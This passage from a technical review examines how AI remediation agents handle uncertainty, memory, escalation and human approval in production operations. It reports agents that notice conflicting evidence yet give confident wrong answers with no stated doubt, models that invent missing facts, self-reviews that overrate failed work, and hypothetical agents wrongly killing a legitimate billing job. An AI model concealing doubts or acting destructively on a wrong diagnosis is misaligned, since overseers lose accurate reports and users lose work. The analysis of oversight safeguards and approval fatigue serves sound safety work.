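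All four agents were overconfident late in their runs, but averaging across steps hid this. The first agent's estimates were about 17 points too low at step 1 and 32 points too high at step 6. Its calibration error across all steps was 12.5 points, which hides the size and direction of the late error. A statistical correction fitted to all the steps together cut the overall error to 2.8 points but left the late gap almost unchanged. A remediation agent's late steps are probably the ones just before a repair, so calibration at those steps matters more than the average over the whole investigation.

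The step number was a good signal of failure in the household tasks because failing runs tended to continue until the step limit. On the easiest type of chore, Qwen took 16 steps on average and succeeded 97% of the time. On the hardest, it took 46 steps and succeeded 13.5% of the time. Claude Code's long searches of healthy networks in FaulT-Bench fit the same pattern. A rule that pages an engineer after, say, 20 checks might therefore work better than asking the agent how well it is progressing. But the rule would miss an agent that quickly makes a wrong diagnosis, such as one that mistakes the billing run for a fault and kills it after three checks.

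The models also made mistakes early and with high confidence. In the household runs that contained an error, the first error came about a third of the way through for Qwen and a fifth for Llama. At that step, both models gave their action more than an 84% chance of being right. About 60% of these runs later returned to their state before the error, but 10% or fewer succeeded, because recovering had used up the remaining steps.

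*Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) reports that confidence moved the other way in programming. Across 100 difficult coding tasks, estimates of the chance of success fell as the work went on in 97% of runs with Claude Opus 4.5 and 71% of runs with GPT-5.2-Codex. They fell by similar amounts in runs that succeeded and runs that failed, so the growing doubt was of little use as a warning. Three-quarters of the way through, Claude's average estimate was 17%, but it succeeded in 27% of the tasks. Together, the two studies suggest that even the direction of the error depends on the task, so a team would have to measure it for its own agent.

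An agent can also judge whether an event is familiar by searching its memory for similar incidents, without using the model's confidence. Unrelated alerts share so much vocabulary that they look alike, so Senja and colleagues had to set a fairly high similarity threshold for ARGUS, the agent that diagnoses Kubernetes alerts. With a lower threshold, the search would return a "similar" incident for almost any alert, and a novel event would appear to have a precedent.

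### Noticing a gap and keeping quiet about it

An agent may recognize a problem with its evidence and leave it out of its report. Sun, Jiménez Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026), in *Accurate but Not Humble*, measured the two behaviours separately. (This is a different group from the Sun and colleagues who wrote about change management.) They chose questions on which a model was confident and wrong, so that a search should turn up evidence against its belief. They then scored each run on three points:

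- **Identify:** did the agent notice the conflict while working (an F1 score)?
- **Solve:** after noticing, did it make a new search or calculation and finish cleanly?
- **Escalate:** if its final answer was wrong, did that answer admit any uncertainty?

On BrowseComp, a set of hard web-search questions, Claude Code running on Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 90% on Identify, 38% on Solve and 0% on Escalate. It got roughly 50 of the 116 questions wrong, and none of those wrong answers mentioned any doubt. Agents tended to come across the conflicting information in the first tenth of a run, so a doubt could get lost in the many steps that followed. An engineer who reads only the conclusion of a long investigation would not learn of that doubt.

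Results varied between sets of questions. The same agent scored 50% on Escalate in another set, but it got only two of those questions wrong, so the figure represents one answer. The scores are also approximate because another model, GPT-5, assigned them. It agreed with the majority of three human judges on 70% of a sample for Identify and 72% for Escalate.

Sun and colleagues then added a short instruction to consider other interpretations of the evidence and name unresolved conflicts. On one set of questions, GPT-5's Escalate score rose from 1.6% to 60.7%, while its accuracy fell from 30.1% to 23.2%. Claude Code's score rose from 13.9% to 60.8%, and its accuracy fell from 8.3% to 3.7%. The models could evidently express doubt when told to, but most agents became less accurate.

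Escalate is calculated only from wrong answers, so an agent that added "I may be wrong" to every answer would score 100%. The equivalent in operations is an agent that pages an engineer for every alert. *Act or Escalate?* (2026) avoids this problem by setting explicit penalties for mistakes and for escalation, then comparing a model's choices with the best policy under those penalties.

The older benchmark *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) covers single questions instead of long runs. It gave 20 models more than 35,000 questions that they should have declined to answer. One asks how much of a drug to give a dog at 5 mg per kilogram, without stating the dog's weight. Larger models were hardly better at declining than small ones. Two models with extra training in step-by-step reasoning declined 24% less often, on average, than the versions without it. These reasoning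 models often invented the missing information, and their reasoning sometimes expressed doubt before they gave a definite answer. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) similarly reports that reasoning models detect internally that a problem has no solution but still fail to say so.

The models in AbstentionBench date from 2024 and early 2025, so its percentages should not be applied to current models. The dosage question is still a fair analogy for the remediation problem, because an agent that has a load reading but no record of who started the job is also missing a fact it needs.

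Training can make agents speak up. Xie, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *EARS*, worked on an assistant that answers shop owners' questions at the e-commerce company Shopify. A coordinating model passes each question to a smaller specialist model, which used to answer even when it couldn't do so properly. The researchers collected about 13,900 real interactions, including 1,086 in which the specialist should have declined, and trained it to give one of four reasons:

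- the request is ambiguous
- some information is missing
- the specialist can't do what the request requires
- another specialist should have received it

The share of correct responses rose from 68.5% to 78.9%. The reason for a refusal matters as much as the refusal itself, because the coordinator can use it to request missing information or send the question elsewhere. Similarly, a remediation agent's report is more useful if it says "I have no record of who started this job" than if it says "confidence: 55%".

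Very little of this evidence comes from operations:

| Source | What the agents did | Operations? |
|---|---|---|
| Lin and colleagues | Looked up answers and did simulated chores | No |
| Kaddour and colleagues | Fixed and extended software | No, though close to some repair work |
| Sun and colleagues | Answered questions, mostly by searching | No |
| Kirichenko and colleagues | Answered single questions | No |
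| Xie and colleagues | Analysed data for shop owners | A live business system, but no incidents |
| Senja and colleagues | Diagnosed Kubernetes faults | Yes, in ten scenarios |

In ARGUS, the only operations case, the developers had already stopped relying on the model's stated confidence. None of these tests checked whether an agent noticed that a legitimate event was unfamiliar.

### Retraining a detector

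Conventional anomaly detectors have a simple way to do better next time, which is to train again on newer data. A team can do this on a schedule or wait until a drift detector reports that the data have changed. Poenaru-Olaru, Karpova and colleagues (2024), in *Is Your Anomaly Detector Ready for Change?*, compared the two on public records of Yahoo's web traffic and Amazon's cloud servers. These are the F1 scores of a neural-network detector that trained only on the most recent data:

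| | Never retrained | Retrained on a schedule | Retrained after drift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yahoo | 0.37 | 0.46 | 0.41 |
| Amazon | 0.31 | 0.37 | 0.36 |

Both kinds of retraining helped, and retraining on a schedule helped slightly more. Training on the whole history instead of only the recent part gave lower scores, at most 0.42 for Yahoo and 0.34 for Amazon. But the Yahoo records cover two months or less, which is too short to test events that recur every three months, such as the billing run. A detector trained only on the last few weeks will have no data from the previous run.

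*Prepared for the Unknown* (Poenaru-Olaru, van 't Hof and colleagues, 2025), a later study at the bank ING, found a stronger case for waiting for drift before retraining. It used a model that forecasts processor and memory use two weeks ahead on eight machines. Retraining after drift instead of monthly reduced the number of retrainings by 50% to 67%. Seven of the 16 forecasts became more accurate, eight became less accurate and one did not change. Most of the changes were a few per cent.

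The exception was a machine whose load changed suddenly and briefly. Its memory forecast had a 19% larger error under drift-triggered retraining. After each alarm, the drift detector stops checking for drift until it has collected enough data for a new baseline, and it apparently missed further changes during the pause. The first retraining also came too soon to include much of the new pattern. A billing run that lasts a few hours is a similarly short, sudden change. Poenaru-Olaru and colleagues recommend retraining on a schedule for machines with such changes.

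Neither study solves the main problem, because retraining teaches a detector what is common, and somebody still has to decide what is acceptable. In the 2024 study, the researchers removed known anomalies from the neural network's training data. If an engineer has marked the billing run as an anomaly, the detector will not learn to treat it as normal, but it will learn to treat an unnoticed memory leak as normal. ING's process includes a person, but that person checks whether the retrained model is safe to deploy, not whether the behavior it has learned is acceptable.

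### What Amazon's Kiro agent remembers

A language-model agent can learn without retraining by writing notes for its later sessions. *How We Learned to Trust an AI Agent to Triage Production Incidents* (Somarouthu, 2026) describes an agent that does this for the team behind Kiro, Amazon's AI coding tool. The agent investigates alerts and recommends an action, and an engineer decides what to do. Of its tool calls, 96.9% are read-only. After one alarm at 2:33 on a Sunday morning, it posted a diagnosis in under 14 minutes.

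The agent has 107 playbooks, each for one kind of situation. It keeps only an index of them in its prompt and opens the full text of a playbook when a ticket matches. Its knowledge grows in three ways:

- When an engineer corrects the agent, the system stores the correction and includes it in every later session. The agent also edits the document that misled it.
- The system condenses closed tickets into an archive, which later sessions search first.
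- After an unfamiliar incident, the agent drafts a new playbook or an addition to an old one, and engineers review the draft.

One alarm on a new model looked like a general capacity shortage. The agent matched each error to the servers that handled the request and found that 96.5% of the errors came from two isolated groups of servers. The cause was a hidden bug in another system. The playbook for such alarms now includes a step that breaks errors down by server group.

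The process has also failed, because the software that captured lessons used to accept whatever text was waiting and so saved raw ticket comments from interrupted sessions as lessons. The team now checks that each lesson has the right structure, and a nightly job removes bad entries. These measures should catch a stray comment, but they would not catch a false lesson in the right format, such as "restarting the orders service cures latency spikes".

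For difficult judgements, the agent consults models from three companies and gathers more evidence if they disagree. Agreement does not reliably mean the models are right. Kaddour and colleagues asked three models to predict whether each coding task would succeed. All three made the same prediction on 87% of the tasks, but only 13% of those shared predictions were right.

All of this is the developer's account of its own product. It shows how a team can organize an agent's learning, but it is not a controlled test of whether the agent makes fewer mistakes as its library grows.

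Other projects differ in how much they involve people. *Human-in-the-Loop Runbook Improvement with Agentic Support Automation*, which reports a 17-week Amazon study of 232 incidents, describes a bot that guides an operator through the repair and then suggests edits to the written procedure. *Agents That Remember*, from the University of Washington, describes a system in which agents write and maintain the shared knowledge base themselves, and operators can insert corrections. The second approach needs less labour, but a wrong entry can influence other agents before a person reads it.

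### The feedback trap

Suppose a one-off report slows the orders database at 03:00, and the agent restarts the orders service at 03:08. The report finishes at 03:10, the delays end, and the alert clears. The agent writes in its memory: "Latency spike on orders. Restarted service. Resolved." But the restart didn't fix the delays, and it interrupted some customers.

Google's AI Operator can make the same mistake in a single incident, but memory turns one mistake into evidence for the next. Take 20 such spikes, of which 18 are harmless and 2 are real faults. Assume that 90% of the harmless ones would end within minutes anyway, and that a restart cures 90% of the faults. An agent that restarts the service every time will see:

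| | Spikes | Alerts that clear after the restart | Real repairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless | 18 | 16.2 | 0 |
| Faults | 2 | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| Total | 20 | 18 | 1.8 |

The agent's memory shows a 90% success rate, but only a tenth of those successes were repairs. The alert is equally likely to clear after a harmless spike and after a fault, so its clearing doesn't help distinguish the two. Since the agent always restarts the service, it never sees a spike end by itself. If it learns from this record to act faster, it will have even less chance to see that happen.

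The opposite error can also sustain itself. An agent might dismiss an intermittent fault as a false alarm, see the symptom disappear for the night, and store the case as harmless. When the fault returns, the agent will find a precedent for dismissing it.

Asking the agent to review its own repair is a weak defence. After the coding tasks, Kaddour and colleagues had each model judge the finished work of an agent running on the same model:

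| Model | Average predicted success | Actual success |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 73% | 35% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 77% | 22% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 61% | 27% |

The reviewers did better when the instructions told them to look for bugs. In one case, a reviewer gave a small, incorrect change an 85% chance of being correct because it looked reasonable. A reviewer told to look for bugs found that a later part of the program would discard the new data, and gave the change a 25% chance. Across all the models, the share of failed work that reviewers gave at least a 70% chance of being correct fell from 72% to 45%.

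For GPT-5.2-Codex, however, the new instruction lowered the estimates for good and bad work almost equally. A simple statistical correction to the original estimates would have improved calibration more. The equivalent question for a restart, "what else could have ended this spike?", is worth asking, but the agent can answer it only if it can find the record of the report.

### Getting honest feedback

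**Human labels.** An engineer who knows about the report can correct the agent's memory. But people mostly correct the mistakes they notice, and nobody has a reason to look once an alert has cleared. A team should therefore check a random sample of the cases the agent recorded as repaired or dismissed. If 5% of those records are wrong, a sample of 30 has a 79% chance of including at least one wrong record (1 − 0.95³⁰). Engineers can be wrong too, so each label should include the evidence for it.

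**Delayed action.** The agent can sometimes wait to see whether a spike clears without a restart. Suppose it leaves a random half of the low-risk spikes alone for 15 minutes. With the same numbers as before, 90% of the restarted spikes clear, and so do 81% of those left alone (90% of the 90% that are harmless). The restart's real benefit is 9 percentage points, although its recorded success rate in the agent's memory was 90%.

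Measuring a difference that small reliably would take about 240 spikes in each half, or two years at 20 spikes a month. A few delays are still useful, because even one spike that ends untouched shows that such spikes don't always need a repair. The result applies only to cases that were safe to leave alone, which may differ from the serious ones.

A team can test the agent by replaying recordings of past events. iLert evaluates its incident agent on recorded live investigations, as its chief executive explains in SE Radio's *Birol Yildiz on Building an Agentic AI SRE* (2026). Replay is especially useful for spikes that ended without intervention. If the agent recommends a restart for 15 of 20 such spikes, the team has found 15 unneeded repairs without touching a live service. The agent must not have access to notes that people wrote after the event, because they would give away the answer.

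A recording can't show what a different action would have done. If an engineer restarted the service in the original incident, nobody knows whether the spike would have ended anyway, and replaying the incident doesn't answer that.

The agent can record only what it observed, even if it has concluded more. "Latency returned to normal two minutes after a restart; cause unknown" is true whether or not the restart helped. An engineer who later finds a report explaining the cause can add it to that entry. Marking the incident "Resolved" would give engineers no reason to look for the cause.

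### What one new event can teach

After seeing its first quarterly billing run, an agent can store the job's name, its owner, the account that sends the queries, the date of the next run, and the usual load and duration. When the job runs again in three months, it will be familiar, and the agent will have a record to compare it against.

The agent can't learn from one case how often the run causes trouble. If a run goes wrong with probability p each time, the chance of n harmless runs in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The largest p that still gives such a record a 5% chance is:

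| Harmless runs so far | Time needed | Fault rate that the record cannot rule out |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | First run | 95% |
| 4 | 1 year | 53% |
| 10 | 2.5 years | 26% |
| 59 | Almost 15 years | 5% |

The agent will usually have other reasons to expect less trouble than this, such as experience with similar jobs. But its own record of the run proves very little for years, and conditions change in the meantime. If the company doubles its customers, the next run may not fit on the disk. The agent should use the record to predict what the run will look like, but still check the run's effect and duration each time.

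An unrelated event, such as a product launch, will have a different owner, schedule and pattern of load, so most of the facts about the billing run won't help, but the agent can reuse the method it used to find them. If it explained the billing run by looking up who had started the queries, it can do the same for a launch. Kiro's new playbook step is also a reusable method, since breaking errors down by server group could help with many faults besides the bug that prompted it. The billing run may also have revealed that the agent couldn't read the finance department's schedule, and giving it access would help with later events that nobody has anticipated.

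The wording of a lesson determines which later events the agent applies it to. "Heavy database load on the last night of the quarter, from the billing account, is the finance department's job" will be useful in three months and do little harm otherwise. "Heavy database load with few customers is usually harmless" also fits the one case the agent has seen, but would lead the agent to ignore the next query that never finishes.

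## Deciding whether to act, wait or ask

An agent will often have to choose while still unsure, even after searching every record it can reach. The best choice depends on how likely a fault is and how much harm each kind of mistake would do.

### A threshold for acting

Suppose the first quarterly billing run saturates a database, and the agent cannot find out who started the query. It estimates a probability p that the query is a fault, a runaway that will never finish. Killing a legitimate query does harm a, because the finance department loses hours of work. Leaving a runaway query alone does harm m, because customers' orders keep failing. The expected costs are:

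cost of acting = (1 − p) · a

cost of holding back = p · m

Acting is cheaper when (1 − p) · a < p · m, which rearranges to:

act if p > a / (a + m)

If both mistakes are equally harmful, the agent should act when a real fault is more than 50% likely. If an unneeded repair does nine times as much harm as a missed fault, the threshold is 90%. In Patil's scenario, the threshold applied to an anomaly score instead, and the agent's logged reasoning included nothing about the harm a mistaken rollback would do.

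The formula assumes that the repair completely fixes a real fault. *Serve Now or Improve Later?* (2026) derives the same kind of threshold for a system that lends computing capacity to self-improvement and may need it back when an alert warns of a burst of requests. In that threshold, the harm of missing a real burst includes only the loss that acting early would avoid. If killing the query would prevent only half the harm from a real fault, the agent should likewise halve m, which raises the threshold.

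### What a question is worth

Let a be 40 and m be 60, in thousands of dollars, and let p be 0.3. The threshold is 40/100, or 40%, and p is below it, so the agent should not kill the query. It could also ask the finance department. Assume that asking costs 2 in interrupted work, that the answer is always right, and that the delay adds 10 to the cost if there is a fault.

| Choice | Cost if it is a fault (30%) | Cost if it is harmless (70%) | Expected cost |
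|---|---|---|---|
| Kill the query | 0 | 40 | 28 |
| Hold back | 60 | 0 | 18 |
| Ask finance | 12 | 2 | 5 |

Asking has by far the lowest cost. *Gather or Act?* (2026), a paper on incidents in industrial plants, defines the value of information as the cost of the best direct action minus the cost of gathering evidence. Here that value is 18 − 5 = 13.

With these costs, the agent should ask whenever p is between 4% and 76%. Below 4%, a fault is too unlikely to justify the interruption. Above 76%, the agent should kill the query at once, because the interruption and delay outweigh the risk of killing a legitimate query.

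Changing one assumption at a time can change the answer:

| Change | Act | Hold back | Ask | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28 | 18 | 5 | Ask |
| A slow reply adds 55 instead of 10 | 28 | 18 | 18.5 | Hold back |
| An unneeded repair costs 4 instead of 40 | 2.8 | 18 | 5 | Act |
| The person is right 83% of the time | 28 | 18 | 12.3 | Ask |
| The chance of a fault is 80% | 8 | 48 | 10 | Act |

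The range in which asking is best narrows as a slow reply becomes more harmful. If the delay adds 40, the range is 10% to 47.5%. At 55 it disappears, because a real fault has done nearly all its damage by the time the answer arrives.

The agent might take a reversible action, such as slowing the query down instead of killing it. If the query is the billing run, it finishes late but loses no work, so the harm might be only 4. Even if slowing a runaway query left a tenth of the damage in place, the expected harm would be 0.3 × 6 + 0.7 × 4 = 4.6, slightly less than that of asking.

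Employees judged 83% of alarms correctly in the field study by Moosmann and colleagues. Someone that accurate will sometimes be wrong, but asking them is still better than guessing.

**An uncertain p.** Suppose the chance of a fault is either 10% or 50%, depending on whether the query comes from an approved program, and the agent considers both equally likely. The average is still 30%, so the expected losses from killing the query and holding back are still 28 and 18. But if nobody is available to answer, a search could now change the agent's decision. If the search shows 10%, the agent holds back, with an expected loss of 6, and if it shows 50%, the agent kills the query, with an expected loss of 20. These average 13, which is 5 less than holding back without searching, so the search is worth up to 5. If someone is available, the agent should ask them in either case, and the search adds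 nothing.

Asking also limits the damage from a badly calibrated p. If the agent estimates p at 30% when the true chance is 80%, the expected loss is 48 from holding back and 10 from asking, which is only 2 more than from the best choice.

Whether an agent should ask depends on how much the expert is likely to help, as well as on how unsure the agent is. Lin and colleagues describe Chow's 1970 rule, in which a classifier declines to answer whenever its confidence falls below a level set by the penalty for declining. A later approach, learning to defer, hands a case over only if the model's expected loss exceeds the expert's expected loss plus a penalty for asking. If the database team can't distinguish a storage fault from an index rebuild either, asking them wastes time, however unsure the agent is.

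Lin and colleagues point out that two situations can have the same risk of failure even though a quick question would prevent failure in one and it is already too late to help in the other. An agent that kills the query before asking about it is in the second situation.

### When waiting brings information

Waiting is useful if the possible explanations predict different things over the next few minutes. Take a latency spike with the same costs and the same 30% chance of a fault. Suppose 90% of harmless spikes end within ten minutes but faults do not, and that a ten-minute delay adds 10 if there is a fault. The spike will persist with probability 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.37. In that case:

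P(fault | still there) = 0.3 / 0.37 ≈ 81%

The agent should then act. The plan has an expected loss of 5.8, made up of 0.3 × 10 = 3 for the delay and 0.07 × 40 = 2.8 for the occasional unneeded repair. That is almost as good as asking, and it interrupts nobody.

The same plan fails for a six-hour billing run, because p would still be 30% after ten minutes, and a real fault could have done more damage by then.

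How fast damage grows depends on the fault. The customer's import described earlier would do no harm until it filled the disk, ten hours later, so an agent could wait for the customer to reply. Other faults leave seconds. *Compute-Bounded Security Assurance* (2026) models this as a race between a defence and a harmful event. If harm arrives at rate α, detection at rate γ, and the response then takes a fixed time t, the chance of preventing the harm is:

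P(prevent) = γ / (α + γ) · e^(−αt)

If harm takes an average of 50 seconds to occur and detection takes an average of 10, an immediate response prevents 83% of harmful events, while a response that takes 30 seconds prevents only 46%. These average times are assumptions. The model counts the harm from delay but not any harm from the response itself, so an agent that used it alone would always respond as fast as possible.

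Often the agent doesn't know how long it has to respond. In *Gather or Act?*, a plant will shut down at an unknown time unless someone responds correctly. The paper treats waiting as a direct action, like a repair, and making a new observation as a separate choice. It also gives each piece of evidence an expiry time, so an agent that saw customers' orders succeeding at 14:05 should check again before relying on that at 14:35.

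### What an agent can undo

An unneeded repair does less harm if it can be undone, but the existence of an opposite command does not guarantee that an action is reversible. An agent that kills a billing run can start it again, but it cannot recover the lost hours.

Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, sort agents' actions into five classes, from R0 for actions that only read data to R4 for effects such as sending information to outsiders. Exact restoration, class R1, has three requirements:

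- a complete record of the earlier state
- permission for the agent to write that state back without anyone's help
- no outside party that has seen the changed state or acted on it

Class R2 allows a small, agreed difference from the original. Any action that the system does not recognize goes into R4 by default.

Their tests show that undoing an action exactly can erase changes made since. An agent created a database table, and someone else then added a row to it. Deleting the table returned the database to its original condition but also erased the row. Restoring a saved copy of a file likewise erased later edits. A safer procedure restored the old version only if nobody had changed the file since, or merged the changes and stopped when they overlapped.

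Rollbacks have this problem on a larger scale. Papapanagiotou and colleagues warn that when AI tools produce dozens of changes in quick succession, returning to an old version may remove bug fixes and security patches made since. They recommend switching off only the faulty feature where possible.

STRATUS, a research system for cloud repairs, is designed to undo its own changes. According to *POLAR* (2026), it divides a repair into short transactions and saves a checkpoint for each. An undo agent keeps a list of the actions taken, and STRATUS uses a measure of severity to decide whether to keep or reverse each transaction. *Advancements in Cloud-Native Systems* (2026) reports that STRATUS's success rate was at least 1.5 times that of earlier agents in tests on two benchmarks. The undo mechanism protects against repairs that visibly make things worse. But if the severity measure depended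 on load or open alerts, STRATUS would keep a mistaken repair such as killing the billing run.

An action's blast radius (how widely its effects spread) matters as well as its reversibility. *Safe Remediation as Risk-Constrained Intervention Decision in Microservice Systems* (Dai, Yan and colleagues, 2026) compares restarting a database with clearing a cache. Both might have a 70% chance of fixing a problem, but the restart scores 0.70 for blast radius and 0.25 for reversibility, while clearing the cache scores 0.10 and 0.98. The paper's system also estimates epistemic uncertainty from disagreement between five models. It rejects an action that fails on any of these three measures, however promising the action looks overall.

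In one test, a network fault hit a payment service. The standard repair was a restart, which could have corrupted payments in progress. The system rejected the restart as too hard to reverse and instead drained the existing connections, which resolved the incident in 52 seconds.

Across the whole test, 11.2% of the system's decisions were false remediations, meaning actions that failed or made things worse, compared with 18.3% for a fixed set of written procedures. The system referred 36.5% of decisions to a person. It could also choose to do nothing, but the researchers injected a fault into every case, so the test doesn't measure how often it would leave a healthy service alone.

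### The load balancers that removed healthy machines

Limiting how much an automatic system can change may help even when its diagnosis is wrong. The AWS outage of October 2025 is an example, though it involved conventional automation rather than a language-model agent and began with a real fault. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* explains that two copies of a program for updating internet addresses interfered with each other, leaving DynamoDB, an important database service, without an address in the Northern Virginia region. Engineers restored the address by 2:25 AM Pacific time on 20 October, but the failure had also disrupted the system that starts new virtual machines.

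By 5:28 AM new machines were starting again, but a backlog delayed the network settings that they needed to communicate. This caused a second problem in AWS's Network Load Balancers, which spread incoming traffic across many machines:

1. The system that checks the load balancers' health brought new machines into service before their network settings had arrived.
2. Some health checks then failed even though the load balancers and the machines behind them were healthy.
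3. The automation removed the apparently unhealthy machines from service and returned them when the next check passed. This repeated switching overloaded the health-check system.
4. The resulting delays triggered automatic failover, which takes a whole availability zone (a separate group of data centres) out of service for a load balancer.
5. Where the remaining zones could not carry all the traffic, customers' connections failed.

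AWS's monitoring detected the problem at 6:52 AM. At 9:36 AM, engineers disabled the automatic failover, which brought the healthy machines back and ended the extra connection errors. They turned it back on at 2:09 PM, after the virtual-machine service had recovered. Meanwhile, the failed checks had also led other automation to shut down machines running AWS's Lambda service.

Unlike the alert about the billing run, these were false positives, because the machines were not doing anything unusual. The decision problem is still similar, because removing a machine was a reasonable response to one failed check but harmful when repeated across many machines.

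The threshold formula treats a, the harm from an unneeded repair, as fixed, but here each removal made the next one more dangerous. If ten machines each run at 60% of capacity, removing one raises the others to 67%, which does no harm. Removing four raises the others to 100%, and removing a fifth would require the remaining five to run at 120%. The failed checks also shared one cause, so they were not independent evidence. A sudden burst of failures may mean that the checking system itself is faulty.

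AWS planned a "velocity control mechanism" to limit how much capacity one load balancer can remove when failed checks trigger a failover. In the ten-machine example, a limit of three would keep the load at or below 86% even if every check were wrong. But if five machines really had failed, two of them would keep receiving traffic until someone stepped in.

AWS already had a related safeguard. *Health checks for your target groups* explains that if every target fails its check, the load balancer ignores the results and sends traffic to all of them. But this applies only when every target appears to have failed, so a false alarm that covers half the machines can still remove half the capacity.

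### Google's separate execution service

Google applies similar limits to AI Operator, its remediation agent. Papapanagiotou and colleagues rank such agents by how much they do without a person:

| Level | Investigates | Approves the repair | Carries it out | Handles complex, multi-step repairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L0 | Person | Person | Person | Person |
| L1 | Agent | Person | Person | Person |
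| L2 | Agent | Person | Agent | Person |
| L3 | Agent | Agent, for defined cases | Agent | Person |
| L4 | Agent | Agent | Agent | Agent |

AI Operator works at L2 for critical operations and at L3 for minor incidents. Agents that make repairs start at L2 and move up for specific kinds of incident only after performing well against records that experts have verified. Engineers supply many of these records when they declare an incident over and confirm which repair they used. The records therefore probably contain few cases where the right response was to do nothing, so a high score may be weak evidence that an agent can handle unfamiliar benign events.

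AI Operator cannot change live systems directly. It sends each request to a separate execution service, called Actus, which follows fixed rules:

1. Actus offers a list of permitted tools and turns the agent's request into an exact plan.
2. It performs a dry run, which predicts the effects of the plan without changing anything. It also checks that the action relates to an open incident and looks for other actions already under way.
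3. If the risk score is high or the live system looks anomalous, it lowers an L3 request to L2 and sends it to an engineer for approval.
4. After the action, it monitors whether the repair succeeded.

Engineers also have a "Red Button" that can pause all agent actions, block new ones or remove L3 permission everywhere. Before moving traffic away from a group of machines, the service verifies enough capacity exists elsewhere. It also limits how often such actions can occur. These checks apply to people as well as agents.

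Suppose AI Operator asked to kill the first billing run. The dry run would pass, because it predicts what an action will do but doesn't check whether anyone needs the billing run. The check for an open incident would probably pass too, since the mistaken alert could have opened one. The referral in step 3 is the most likely safeguard, because a database at 95% load on a quiet night looks anomalous, so an engineer would have a chance to ask finance.

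The risk score takes into account current deployments, active incidents and the time of day, because moving traffic may be safe on an ordinary afternoon and dangerous at a regional peak. In a companion article, two of Papapanagiotou's co-authors, Malesevic and Heiser, add that agents can look up the risks that past incidents revealed. A first-time event has no such history. Real faults also make the system look anomalous, so this safeguard will delay some urgent repairs. Google doesn't report how often requests go to an engineer or how often the engineer refuses.

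### Does frequent referral recreate alert fatigue?

Engineers adopted remediation agents partly to escape constant interruptions. An agent that refers every unfamiliar case to them may interrupt them with approval requests instead of false alarms. In a survey by the monitoring company Splunk, reported in Computer Weekly, 13% of respondents worldwide said they deliberately ignored or suppressed alerts.

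The best measurements of approval fatigue come from programming. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97% of its coding agent's permission requests. In a controlled study, the company replaced one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the 1,053 paid testers caught it. The share fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. An automatic check caught 89% of the same commands. Anthropic used the study to promote that check, and the testers were not working on their own systems, where they might have been more careful.

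In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code from AI agents. Between the first and last tenth of their reviews, the approval rate rose from 27.9% to 42.4% and comments fell by 22%. The approval rate for human code in the same projects did not rise. The agents may have improved during the study, so some of the extra trust could have been justified. The typical delay before a review also grew, from 3.9 hours to 13.5.

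Asking can be worse than not asking if the engineer approves proposals inattentively. In the billing example, suppose the agent proposes to kill the query and the engineer approves everything. The expected loss is 33, made up of 28 for acting and 5 for the question and delay. If the engineer catches 13.6% of unneeded repairs, the expected loss is still 29.2. The engineer would have to catch more than 54% of them before asking had a lower expected loss than leaving the query alone.

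The objection is therefore strong against asking for approval of every action, but weaker against asking a few well-chosen questions. Anthropic's users rejected only 3% of requests about individual actions, but 39% of the plans its agent presented for approval. Plans may contain more to disagree with, but people evidently still refuse some kinds of request. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) found that many approval requests showed a command without explaining its effects. For example, "Kill query 4471?" is harder to judge than "This will stop a job from the billing account that has been running for two hours. I could not find its owner."

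Network operators described a similar preference in *The Abstention Protocol* (2026), a paper on a system that diagnoses faults in data-centre networks. When the system abstains, it blocks automatic repairs and sends engineers a summary of the missing data and the partial evidence it has. The operators said that a confident wrong diagnosis took them twenty minutes to disprove. Internal reviews found that abstention cut mistaken automatic repairs by more than 80%, though blocking every automatic repair would have prevented all of them.

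Some referrals are also avoidable. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) separates the interruption a question causes from the time someone spends answering it, so an agent that finds the answer itself can withdraw the question and save that person the time. Grouping related alerts also reduces the number of questions. If a product launch sets off twelve alerts and an engineer needs five minutes for each, the last answer arrives after an hour, whereas one question about the launch could settle them all.

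Dai and colleagues measured the trade-off between referrals and mistakes. With a strict safety limit, their system referred 48.2% of decisions to a person, and 7.8% of its decisions were false remediations. With a loose limit, the figures were 18.4% and 16.2%. The system also refers fewer cases when engineers are busy. The referral rate drops to 2.8% at a load of 0.8, on a scale where 1 is presumably full capacity. This saves engineers' attention, but they are often busiest during large incidents, when an unneeded repair may do the most harm. The decision rule suggests that when a case is below the threshold for acting and nobody can answer in time, the agent should instead hold back or choose a more reversible action.

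In urgent cases, the agent can sometimes both act and ask, by slowing the suspicious query immediately while it checks with finance. Suppose this prevents nine tenths of the damage during the wait and costs the billing run only 1, because the restriction ends when finance replies. The total cost is then 3 whether or not there is a fault, compared with 5 for asking alone.

An organization can also test whether reviewers check requests before approving them. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) warns that if people approve requests as a formality, an agent has more autonomy in practice than its settings suggest. It recommends recording how long approvals take and how often people reject or edit a proposal, and occasionally inserting a wrong proposal, with the action blocked in advance, to see whether the reviewer notices. For a remediation agent, a test proposal could be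 to kill a healthy job that the reviewer has never seen.
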